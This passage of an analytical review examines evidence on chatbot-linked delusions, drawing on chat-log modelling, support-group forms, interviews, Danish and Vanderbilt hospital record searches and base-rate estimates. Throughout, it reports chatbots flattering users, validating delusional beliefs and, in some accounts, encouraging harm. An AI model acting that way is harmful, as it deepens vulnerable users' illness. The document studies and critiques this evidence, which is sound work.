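| User | User | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |

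After a user sends a delusional message, the chance of a delusional reply from the chatbot rises sharply, but the rise has nearly gone by the third turn. A chatbot's delusional message predicts less about what the user will write next, but its effect fades more slowly. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on the user as the longer-lasting of the two, though both are short. Half of the chatbot's influence disappears in 0.81 of a turn, compared with 0.46 of a turn for the user's influence on the chatbot.

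The largest total effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its own later ones, because the effects of successive messages add up. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply for a long stretch, its running total settles at about 3.2, which adds about 4 to the log-odds that the next reply will also be delusional. This raises the probability from 7% to about 81%, before counting any effect of the user's messages. Across the real conversations, the chatbot's earlier replies added an average of 1.09 to its own log-odds and 0.38 to the user's.

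If this is right, it complicates claim 5, that training models to please does the harm. A chatbot that repeats its own earlier nonsense is not necessarily flattering anyone, so a company could train its model to flatter less and the model could still keep building on a single bad reply. But the first bad reply may well have resulted from training to please, and the model can't distinguish replies that result from approval training from replies that only continue the text.

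### Whether prediction within a log shows cause

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without that influence. The fit was clearly worse, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below one in a thousand. Knowing what the chatbot has just written, as well as what the user has written, therefore makes it easier to predict whether the user's next message will be delusional.

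Statisticians call this Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, but it does not by itself show that one thing causes another. A falling barometer, for example, helps to predict a storm without causing it. Mehta and colleagues say that their result is a statistical dependence over time, and that something they did not measure could explain it.

The most obvious unmeasured factor is the user's own belief. Suppose a man who is convinced that he has a secret mission writes "go on", the chatbot describes the next stage, and he replies that he always knew he was chosen. The data show a harmless user message, a delusional reply and then a delusional user message, so the chatbot seems to have influenced him. Yet he may have been equally convinced throughout. The labels record what people wrote, not what they believed, and even the human raters often disagreed about the users' messages.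 When the labels miss a delusion that the user already has, the chatbot's replies can act as a proxy for it and appear to cause the delusional messages that follow.

User steering could produce the same pattern. When Moore and colleagues prepared the logs, they kept one branch of each conversation and dropped the others, including replies the user had regenerated. If a woman regenerates a reply until it calls her a prophet, her next message will probably be about being a prophet, and the model will count this as the chatbot's influence on her. The researchers could partly test this by counting the discarded replies in the original files for the users whose exports include them.

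The model also resets every running total to zero at the start of a new conversation. A delusion persists when someone opens a new chat, so the model probably understates how much of it users carry from one day to the next. Because the model includes only endorsements of delusions, it can't be used to test whether a chatbot that disagreed would have helped.

The chatbots may still have had some influence. People read the replies, and it would be surprising if thousands of messages agreeing with a man's delusion had no effect on him. The model gives a reasonable estimate of how large the effect might be if nothing else explains the pattern. This is modest support for claim 2, that chatbots have made particular people's illness worse, though more delusional messages don't necessarily mean a worse illness.

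The chatbot's effect on itself is easier to believe, because a language model computes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It is also easier to test. A researcher could take a real log, replace one delusional reply with a sensible one, and have the same model write the next reply many times with each version, without putting anyone at risk. Mehta and colleagues consider the equivalent experiment on users unethical, since it would mean trying to draw people into long delusional episodes. They recommend replaying real conversations to find out whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

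### The UCSF and Stanford project

Neither study included medical records, so neither could show whether users were already ill when their messages changed. UCSF (2026) announced a study in January that could fill this gap by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, and expected it to begin later in the year.

Dated records could help show whether heavy chatbot use was a symptom of a patient's illness or contributed to it. If a patient's doctor had noted poor sleep and suspicious ideas in March and the long chats began in April, the chats did not start the illness. If the records showed nothing unusual until several weeks after the long chats began, the heavy use is less likely to have been a symptom, though early signs often go unrecorded. Karthik Sarma also told López González that chatbots might make predisposed people ill sooner. That is harder to establish because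 it requires a comparison with similar patients who did not use chatbots.

The plan covers patients with mental illness in general. If the researchers recruit people regardless of what their chats contain, they will get some whose long conversations did them no harm, and these patients could provide part of the comparison that the 19 logs lack. Sarma mainly hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which depends on having such people. If flattery is as common in ordinary chats as in dangerous ones, for example, a company that restricted access or alerted parents whenever a chatbot flattered someone would be doing so constantly. The project does not appear to have published any results by October 2026.

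## Reports gathered by a support group, and cases counted more than once

Many of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started it in spring 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. He put a form online for people to describe similar experiences and wrote to people who had posted about them on Reddit. Members now support one another in text channels and weekly calls.

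In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week and getting around ten replies, six of which described deaths or hospitalizations. Those six are about 60% of the people who replied but only about 24% of the people he messaged, all of whom had already chosen to post about a crisis.

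Members also searched for cases. According to Futurism, one of them, a software developer, searched the web for words that a friend's deluded wife had used and found hundreds of pages by people who seemed to be in similar trouble. The group has remarked that words such as "recursion" and "spiral" often turn up in separate cases, but this is less surprising if members found some of the cases by searching for such words.

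The group had more than 50 forms by July 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) repeats a later count of almost 300 cases, and CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* says that Brisson has heard from more than 400 people. These figures count people who got in touch, and nobody has confirmed their diagnoses.

### What users and relatives reported

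In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the forms the group received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. They started with 237 and removed 52 that were duplicates, empty or too short to use. Of the remaining 185, users wrote 95 about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. The median age of the people affected was 35, and about two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

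A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account. The raters judged that 102 accounts clearly described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was the belief that the AI was conscious.

The forms describe far fewer deaths than the press did. Four of the 185 accounts report a suicide, whereas 40 of the 61 articles that Chung and colleagues coded for severity concerned a death. Only 39 accounts mention a hospital admission. The group evidently hears from many people whose stories would never have reached a newspaper, though people would fill in the form only if they already believed a chatbot had harmed them.

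The 50 accounts of validation don't mean that chatbots validated delusions about half the time, because the relatives' form had no question about what the chatbot wrote, and many relatives would not have known. The raters found only three accounts in which a chatbot challenged the person's beliefs, but someone reporting a harm has little reason to mention a chatbot's sensible replies.

The users' and relatives' accounts differ greatly on some points and hardly at all on others.

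| Coded as present | Users' own accounts (95) | Relatives' and others' accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

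A person who has lost insight doesn't recognise that he is ill or that his belief may be false, so he is unlikely to report himself as a victim. Michigan Public tells of a man it calls James, who spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret from the company, and his friends knew only that he was excited about an AI project. He realised what had happened when he read the *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks. Before then, James would not have filled in the form, and his friends didn't know enough to do it for him.

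The users' accounts therefore come mainly from people who have recovered some insight, while people who are still deluded usually appear in the data only if someone close to them writes in. Relatives described ongoing symptoms in 24 accounts, and users did so in six.

Illness also affects what a person notices. A man who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may not feel isolated, even though his wife notices that he no longer eats dinner with her. She can't see what the chatbot tells him, which probably explains why users reported encouragement to do harm much more often than relatives did.

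Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may have reported more severe cases. This is probably not the main explanation, because patients and relatives reported hospital admissions about equally often, and an admission is hard for either to overlook.

Differences between the forms may explain some of the difference in reported isolation. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and it listed isolation again among the harms they could tick. If the users' form did not ask about isolation, fewer users would have mentioned it even if they had been just as isolated.

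Morrin and colleagues give a ratio of 11 men to 5 women, based on 80 accounts, but the wording of the form makes this ratio uncertain. Relatives and others submitted 74 of the accounts, and the form asked them "What is your gender?" straight after a question about the affected person's age. Some of them may have given their own gender instead of the affected person's.

### Whether the illness was new

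The accounts mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis for 54.7% of the users who wrote in themselves but only 8.9% of the people whom others described. The relatives' form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% covers only those whose relatives happened to mention one, and the gap does not show that the second group had been much healthier.

Morrin and colleagues combine the two groups and report that 32.4% had a previous mental illness and 5.9% a previous psychotic disorder. Both figures are probably too low. Among the users who wrote about themselves, more than half had an earlier diagnosis, and 8.4% had a psychotic disorder.

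This matters for claim 3, that chatbots have started psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The raters suspected a first presentation of a new mental illness in 83 accounts, including 58.9% of the relatives' accounts and 31.6% of the users' own. More of the relatives' cases may have been new illnesses, or the raters may have had less information about those people's histories and assumed an illness was new when nobody mentioned an earlier one.

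The raters often disagreed about this. Two raters gave the same answer for 74.1% of the accounts and differed on about 48. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.35. They agreed more on whether delusions were present (0.52), and much more on whether the person had lost sleep (0.80) or been admitted to hospital (0.74). Hamilton Morrin settled the disagreements himself, and another psychiatrist could have arrived at a figure well above or below 83.

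Even with perfect agreement, the figure would not support claim 3. A "new mental illness" could be depression or an anxiety disorder, so the 83 are not all first episodes of psychosis. A first episode might also have happened without the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and say that the data can't establish cause or prevalence.

Morrin and Thomas Pollak, the senior author, declare mental health research funding from OpenAI. They say the funding is unrelated to this study and that the company had no part in it. Morrin also declares speaking fees from a Washington State government department and the Canadian Psychological Association. Brisson, another author, is chief executive of the Human Line Project, which campaigns for safer chatbots, and declares no payment for that role. The group supplied the data without charge, and the researchers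 at King's College London coded it without him.

### Interviews with people who had recovered

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. According to their conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, they found the nine in an online community for people with these experiences. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. By April 2026 the researchers had interviewed six more people, whose accounts are not in the published findings.

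Participants often started with practical tasks, such as writing or coding, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on a grand theory. The chatbot praised the work, and some participants came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Several decided it was alive. Some contacted outsiders or tried to patent their discoveries, and some lost sleep or money or fell out with people who raised concerns. One described the appeal as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". Another did not plan to give up chatbots "because I'm too productive with them".

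A remark like the one about being remembered may never appear in a chat log. This one suggests the flattery appealed to an ambition the person already had, which makes it harder to say how much was due to the model's training and how much to what the user wanted from it.

The sequence of events is less informative. Most people start using ChatGPT for practical tasks, and many go on to discuss their feelings with it without becoming deluded, but Yang and colleagues interviewed none of those people. Their participants were also looking back, after joining a community whose members compare experiences and discuss what went wrong. They may have learned there which parts of the story to regard as important.

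### One person in several datasets

The same case can appear in several sources, as Allan Brooks's did. In July 2025, Futurism described an anonymous Toronto man who had asked ChatGPT about pi and was almost certainly Brooks. *The New York Times* named him in August, Steven Adler analysed his log in October, and he sued OpenAI in November. Someone listing cases from these sources could easily have counted him twice, once as the anonymous man and once by name.

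Brooks also helped found the support group. Moore and colleagues thank him and Brisson for putting them in touch with participants. It is not public whether Brooks filled in one of the 185 forms or gave the researchers his own log, but he could have done both. A review of press cases could have included him as well.

Other sources also overlap. Transformer notes that *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* both reported on the Florida man whom police shot dead after he fell in love with an AI character. Moore and colleagues write that some of their 19 participants had appeared in prominent news stories and that "many of these same participants" also took part in the interview study. The table shows the connections.

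| Source | How it found people | Known overlap |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | Tips, lawsuits, the support group | The group's moderators invited reporters to meet members |
| Lawsuits | Lawyers and families | Brooks is also a co-founder of the group |
| 185 forms | The group's website | Unknown, because the group removed identifying details |
| 19 chat logs | A survey, the group, journalists | Some participants had been in the news |
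| Interviews | An online community | Many of the same people as the chat logs |
| Reviews of press cases | Published news stories | Everyone in them had been in the news |

Later research reuses the cases. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reanalyses the same 19 logs. *DelusionEval* uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and since Jared Moore led that project too, many of them may be the same people. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had chatbots play users in simulated conversations based on 18 publicly reported cases. The simulations can show how a model responds to such a user, but they add no new cases.

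Even the 185 forms may include duplicates. If a man and his wife both wrote in, the researchers would have had two accounts of one illness. They screened for duplicates, but the group had already removed names and other identifying details, and the two accounts might have had little in common.

News stories present overlapping sources side by side, which makes them look like separate evidence. CBS News interviewed five people about their delusions, cited the Stanford study of chat logs, and gave Brisson's figure of more than 400. All five interviewees belonged to the support group, which had also supplied participants to the Stanford study, and the figure counted people who had contacted the group's founder.

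Double counting sometimes changes a total only slightly. An investigation by *The Observer*, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), identified 26 lawsuits and reported cases and "a further 376" from the Human Line Project. If all 26 people were also among the 376, the total would fall from 402 to 376, about 6%. Overlap matters much more when someone treats a news story, a lawsuit, the 185 forms, the chat logs and a review of press cases as five separate confirmations.

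Suppose each of the five sources alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3 for claim 2, that chatbots worsened particular people's illness. If the sources were independent, their combined ratio would be 3 to the fifth power, or 243. Someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against the claim would now put them at about 24 to 1 in favour. If all five rested on the same man's chats and memories, the combined ratio would stay close to 3, and the odds would still be about 3 to 1 against. Extra sources on one man are still useful for checking his account. A log can correct his memory, and Moore and colleagues found that the interviews and the journalists' reporting supported what was in the logs.

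Five studies could share a bias even if they had no participants in common. SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind the log and interview studies, recruits with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Few people whose chatbot told them to see a doctor will respond to that question, so studies that recruit this way will have similar findings about harm whether it is common or rare.

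People also get explanations for their episodes from the press and the support group. The Pulitzer Center reports that Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker, became psychotic in spring 2025 while using Grok, xAI's chatbot. He suspected the chatbot at the time. Months later he found an article about Brisson, who told him that hundreds of others had been through something similar. Jim told his mental health worker, who agreed that this fitted his case, and his doctors now attribute the episode to his chatbot use. They may be right, but their opinion is not fully independent of the press and the support group.

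Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and free use of models from OpenAI and Google, and Moore has a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The overlap comes from a shortage of people willing to hand over their chats, not from these financial links. The Human Line Project could give each person a random code and attach it to every form, chat log and interview it helps arrange. Researchers could then measure the overlap by comparing their lists of codes, without learning anyone's name.

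## Searches of hospital records

Every case described so far reached researchers because somebody thought it worth reporting. In a search of hospital records, researchers instead take all the notes that staff wrote about their psychiatric patients over several years, use a computer to pick out those containing words such as "ChatGPT", and read them to judge what the chatbot had to do with the illness. This method can find undramatic cases as easily as dramatic ones, provided that a clinician heard about the chatbot and wrote it down. It also provides a denominator, the total number of patients whose notes were searched, which was not available from the press or the support group.

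### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. They posted the results in November 2025 as *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, and *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* later published them. They searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, from 1 September 2022 to 12 June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, which were generated with ChatGPT. The published list repeats one misspelling and omits "ChatGTP". The search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI".

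The computer search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read them independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that only 11 of the 38 cases mainly concerned delusions. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, in which patients used chatbots to fixate on calories. The rest fell into small categories such as mania, obsessions and anxiety. The figure of 38 is therefore weak evidence about psychosis. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from describing what the 11 patients with delusions believed.

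Even those 11 may include people whom the chatbot did not make worse. The two readers were told to judge whether chatbot use "potentially contributes" to symptoms, and the examples in their instructions included a delusion that was merely about a chatbot.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Psychiatrists have much more reason to record that a chatbot supported a patient's delusion than that it helped with a CV, so these counts don't show that chatbots harm about as many patients as they help.

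These notes are few, but their dates make them more valuable. The search ended the day before *The New York Times* published Kashmir Hill's article about Eugene Torres, so staff wrote the notes before most of the publicity. They were less likely than later clinicians to blame a chatbot just because they had read about such a case. But Østergaard's 2023 warning came from the same region, and some staff may have known of it.

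Notes describing possible harm became more frequent over time. Østergaard told Aarhus University that this was probably partly because staff had become more aware. Some increase was also inevitable, because ChatGPT did not exist for the first three months of the period searched. The trend is therefore not evidence for claim 4, that chatbots have raised the number of people who fall ill.

Østergaard also said that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His warning is reasonable as a precaution, but the study can't establish the risk because, as he and his colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

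### The Vanderbilt records

The American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, written between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They used a wider range of AI terms than the Danish group but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Their final sample was 73 of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care.

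Two raters sorted the 73 into three groups. They put 28 under "AI psychosis", meaning that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, for example to look up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Separating this last group is useful because a careless search would have counted it with the first and found 56 cases.

| | AI psychosis | Neutral use | AI-themed delusions, no recorded use |
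|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric admission | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |
| Diagnosis of schizophrenia | 7 (25%) | 8 (47%) | 5 (18%) |

The raters also used John Torous's typology to classify the chatbot's role in the 28 AI psychosis cases. They judged it an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted none of the roles.

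Those three catalyst cases are the closest the records come to supporting claim 3, that chatbots have started psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The true number could be lower or higher. A rater can't tell from a progress note that a patient would have stayed well, so all three patients might have fallen ill anyway. But Bergson and colleagues reserved "catalyst" for people who had been healthy before. If a chatbot started a first psychosis in a woman with a history of depression, she would be an example of claim 3, but on a strict reading she would not count as a catalyst case.

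The number of amplifier cases also depends on how the term is defined. Only 11 of the 28 patients were not in a first episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. Torous, who reserved the term for patients with a documented history, would exclude those cases. The Vanderbilt raters evidently thought the chatbot had worsened symptoms that were already emerging. They may have been right, but the first symptoms of a first episode are difficult to date even when examining the patient in person.

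Most of the first-episode patients were not new to psychiatry either. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode must have had such a history. The table doesn't give dates, so some may have started medication only when they became psychotic. At least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, if "prior" admissions means admissions before the episode.

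### Why first episodes were so common

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, explained in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that early psychosis is confusing and people going through it are "hungry for answers". This fits other researchers' findings about people typing their strange experiences into search engines.

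The comparison is weaker than it looks because the groups could differ in this way even if early psychosis made nobody more vulnerable. Someone who has had schizophrenia for years may have a hundred notes, any of which might mention that he asked ChatGPT for a recipe. A patient in a first episode may have five notes, all about the crisis, so long-term patients have many more chances to be counted in the neutral group. Staff also usually take a long history when a new patient arrives in crisis, and they talk to the family, who may have seen the chats.

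The raters' judgments could have widened the gap. If a man with a long illness relapses, his clinician may attribute the relapse to missed medication, and a rater will probably accept that. A first episode has no familiar explanation like this, so the chatbot stands out. Age could explain some of the contrast with the group who had AI-themed delusions, since they were typically nine years older and older people generally use chatbots less. It can't explain the contrast with the neutral group, whose median age was 29.

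The groups are also small. The difference between 61% and 29% is statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 57 percentage points. The researchers found no significant differences in psychiatric history, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that the histories were alike. Earlier admissions, for instance, were noticeably rarer in the AI psychosis group.

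Psychiatric News's headline is true of the 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI. The study does not show whether it is true of psychotic patients in general, because it does not include how many of Vanderbilt's psychotic patients were in a first episode or how many of those used chatbots. A better comparison would include every first-episode and long-term patient who used chatbots heavily, and count how many in each group got worse.

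### How far to trust the ratings

The two raters agreed on 86.1% of their decisions about the three groups, and the raters who assigned the chatbot's role agreed on 83.3%. Sheffield settled the disagreements. If the raters used each category about as often as it appears in the final results, these percentages correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8 for the groups and 0.7 for the roles. Both values indicate good agreement and are far higher than the 0.35 for raters of the support group's forms when they judged whether an illness was new.

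The raters' agreement doesn't show that their ratings are correct, because both were reading the same note. If a psychiatrist had written that ChatGPT "fed into" a patient's paranoia, both raters would probably have chosen AI psychosis, whether or not the psychiatrist had seen any of the messages. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

Researchers can validate searches for simpler questions. *The impact of the first UK COVID‐19 lockdown on presentations with psychosis*, a study of older patients in South London, used software to find delusions in clinical notes. In an earlier test on a sample of documents, the software found 85% of the delusions present, and 93% of those it flagged were correct. That test was possible because a reader can tell whether a note describes a delusion. To test a rating of "made worse by a chatbot", researchers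 would need better evidence than the note, such as the patient's chat log and a dated record of his symptoms.

The choice of hospital introduces another bias. According to Psychiatric News, Vanderbilt's clinicians searched the records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Suppose that 100 hospitals each see an average of eight such patients a year. By chance alone, about three of them will see 14 or more in a given year, and their staff are the most likely to notice and publish. A hospital that was searched because its staff noticed a cluster may therefore have more cases than a typical one. The Danish study is less prone to this bias because it covered a whole region's psychiatric services, though that search took place only because Østergaard was interested in the subject.

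The clinicians' impressions and the search are not independent evidence either. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If she or her colleagues wrote notes on them, some or all of those patients are probably among the 28.

The journal article is more cautious than the preprint that the same group posted in June, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. The preprint's abstract called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The published version omits that phrase and says that the design can't establish causation, including for the cluster of cases after GPT-4o's release. This caution is right because the notes show only that clinicians at one hospital believed chatbots were making some patients worse. Their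 judgment moderately supports claim 2, that chatbots have worsened particular people's illness. It is somewhat better evidence than a relative's opinion because these clinicians had examined the patients.

### Questions that nobody asked

Neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots. A case could be counted only if the patient or a relative mentioned chatbot use, or a clinician happened to ask. Many patients don't mention it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 111 who were also in psychological treatment, 71 (64%) had not told their therapist. Young people seem equally private. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About a fifth had asked a chatbot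 for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. Only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

*The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may also admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. A patient who says that he uses ChatGPT "for research" might be put in the neutral group even if the research is about a divine mission he believes he has. It took a peer-support worker to find out what "Noah" had been telling the 19-year-old patient.

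Searches of hospital records can miss cases at three stages, and the losses multiply. Of 100 psychiatric patients whose delusions a chatbot has made worse, researchers would find about 23 if 36 told a clinician, 70% of those clinicians wrote it down, and the search terms caught 90% of the resulting notes. The figure of 36 comes from the survey of people in treatment, and the two percentages are guesses. The survey may also be a poor guide to psychosis, because an alarmed family will often tell the hospital what the patient would not. Still, the searches probably did not find most of the cases, and Østergaard describes his 38 as the "tip of the iceberg".

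He may be right, but the records can't show how many harmful cases went unrecorded. Harmless use is even less likely to be recorded than harmful use. Only 126 of the 53,974 Danish patients, about 0.2%, had a note containing one of the search terms, though far more must have used a chatbot by June 2025. Most of the users whose notes contained none of the terms probably had nothing to report that would interest a psychiatrist.

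Asking every patient can produce very different numbers from searching records. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes an audit at a Nigerian clinic in which two clinicians asked all 28 patients included about AI. Seven reported distress from dealing with chatbots. The audit was tiny and did not concern delusions, so the 25% figure can't be used to estimate rates in Denmark or Tennessee. But a search of the clinic's old notes for "ChatGPT" would probably have found few of the seven, if any.

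### Why 0.013% is not a user's risk

Dividing Vanderbilt's 28 cases by its 215,712 patients gives 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. This figure does not measure the chance that a chatbot will make someone psychotic, because the patients include people who never used a chatbot, and the great majority of chatbot users were not patients at Vanderbilt.

The estimate also doesn't measure the risk for people with a psychotic illness. Bergson and colleagues describe it as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis", but only the 28 had to have that diagnosis. The 215,712 include everyone who received mental health care, most of them presumably for other conditions. If 10,000 of them had a psychotic disorder, the 28 would be 0.28% of that group, more than twenty times the published figure.

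Estimating the risk for patients who use chatbots requires the number of such patients and the true number of cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, notes that surveys put the use of chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%, but that few estimates exist for people in treatment. If 30% of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots and the search found 23% of the cases, as in the imaginary example, there would be about 122 cases among 65,000 users, or 0.19%. If the chatbot had worsened the illness in only half of those cases, the figure would be 0.09%. The risk is presumably much lower than either figure for a healthy person who uses ChatGPT to write emails, but the hospital's records contain no information about such people.

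The Vanderbilt group's 0.013% does not agree with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the group writes that its figure "converges with" OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure is about five times as high, and it covers a single week, includes mania, and counts users who show signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT affected them. Small percentages can easily be similar by coincidence. The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of the 53,974, the same percentage as OpenAI's, though they include people with eating disorders and anxiety.

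The two hospital studies are more comparable with each other. The 11 Danish patients with delusions were 0.02% of those whose records were searched, so both studies found one or two recorded cases per 10,000 psychiatric patients. This suggests that such records are rare in quite different health systems. The patients themselves may be more common, since both searches depended on notes by clinicians who mostly weren't asking about chatbot use.

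### The wave that Torous expected

Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the expected wave of patients never reached his clinic, whereas the Vanderbilt clinicians noticed a rise. The accounts can both be right because the numbers are small. Vanderbilt's 28 cases over more than three years come to about eight a year for the whole medical center. A psychiatrist who saw a tenth of them would meet fewer than one a year on average, and would have a 44% chance of meeting none in any given year.

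Keith Sakata's report of 12 hospital patients in little more than seven months is harder to reconcile with these figures. He was more likely than most psychiatrists to ask about chatbots. He may also have worked in a city where people used chatbots unusually heavily, or counted patients whom the Vanderbilt raters would have put in another group.

The usual reply to Torous, that clinicians don't see what they don't ask about, has some merit. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, only about a third of respondents had encountered a patient using AI for mental health, although they belonged to a society devoted to digital psychiatry. A psychosis specialist quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* had not yet treated a case of psychosis triggered by a chatbot, but he had only recently started asking his patients about chatbots.

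The reply is weaker against Torous, because he directs his hospital's digital psychiatry division and studies these cases, so he is more likely than most psychiatrists to ask. If the true rate were four times what Vanderbilt recorded, a psychiatrist with a tenth of the cases who asked everyone would expect to see about three a year and would rarely go a year without one. Torous did not say that he had seen none. His experience is fair evidence against large numbers of chatbot-induced psychosis cases in his own clinic, but poor evidence about a few extra cases per hospital or about people who recover at home and never see a psychiatrist.

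Østergaard and the Vanderbilt group both want clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use. If hospitals adopt this, the number of recorded cases will jump even if people are not falling ill more often, so researchers comparing one year with the next will need to know when each hospital started asking.

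## How many cases coincidence alone would produce

Hospital records can't show how many chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, but published rates of psychosis in the general population allow a rough estimate. Across the countries studied, about 27 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year.

The estimate also needs a number of users. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week by October 2025. If those people carry an average risk, the calculation is:

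800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000

So about 213,000 weekly users would fall ill in a year, or more than 580 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This estimate uses the October 2025 audience, which was larger than the audience when the first stories appeared. Buck and Maheux give 700 million users for July, which would mean about 186,000 cases a year.

### Changing the assumptions

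The pooled rate of 26.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7, which gives between 176,000 and 254,000 cases. Rates for particular places and ages vary over a much wider range.

| If every user had the rate found in | New cases per 100,000 a year | Cases a year among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| All studies pooled | 26.6 | 213,000 |
| Santiago, Spain (the lowest) | 6.3 | 50,000 |
| The United States (the highest) | 90.0 | 720,000 |
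| People aged 18 to 24 in six countries | 44.2 | 354,000 |
| People aged 60 to 64 in the same countries | 5.5 | 44,000 |

No single row fits a worldwide audience of all ages. But chatbot users are probably younger than the average adult, so the true figure is more likely above 213,000 than below it.

The estimate also depends on how researchers count cases. For psychosis without a major mood disorder, studies using a whole health system's records found about 91 new cases per 100,000 people a year, while studies counting patients who arrived at psychiatric services found about 17. The records include people those services never see, but probably also some mistaken diagnoses. Every version of the calculation gives tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

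### From 213,000 illnesses to a few dozen reports

Most of these people would never appear in a story about AI psychosis. If a woman asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week and then becomes psychotic, nobody will connect the two. A coincidental case resembles the reported ones only if the person used the chatbot for hours a day and discussed the delusional ideas with it, and a friend, doctor or reporter noticed.

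Heavy users probably have a higher risk to begin with. Buck and Maheux's survey figures imply that about 47% of the young people who used AI several times a day scored above the cutoff for psychosis risk, compared with 28% of all the AI users surveyed. If only people above the cutoff became psychotic, the heavy users would have about 1.6 times the average risk. Heavy use may itself cause some of that excess.

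The next table applies this higher risk to two sets of guesses. Only the base rate and the total audience of 800 million come from published figures.

| Step | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Users living where English-speaking reporters would hear of a case | 160 million | 160 million |
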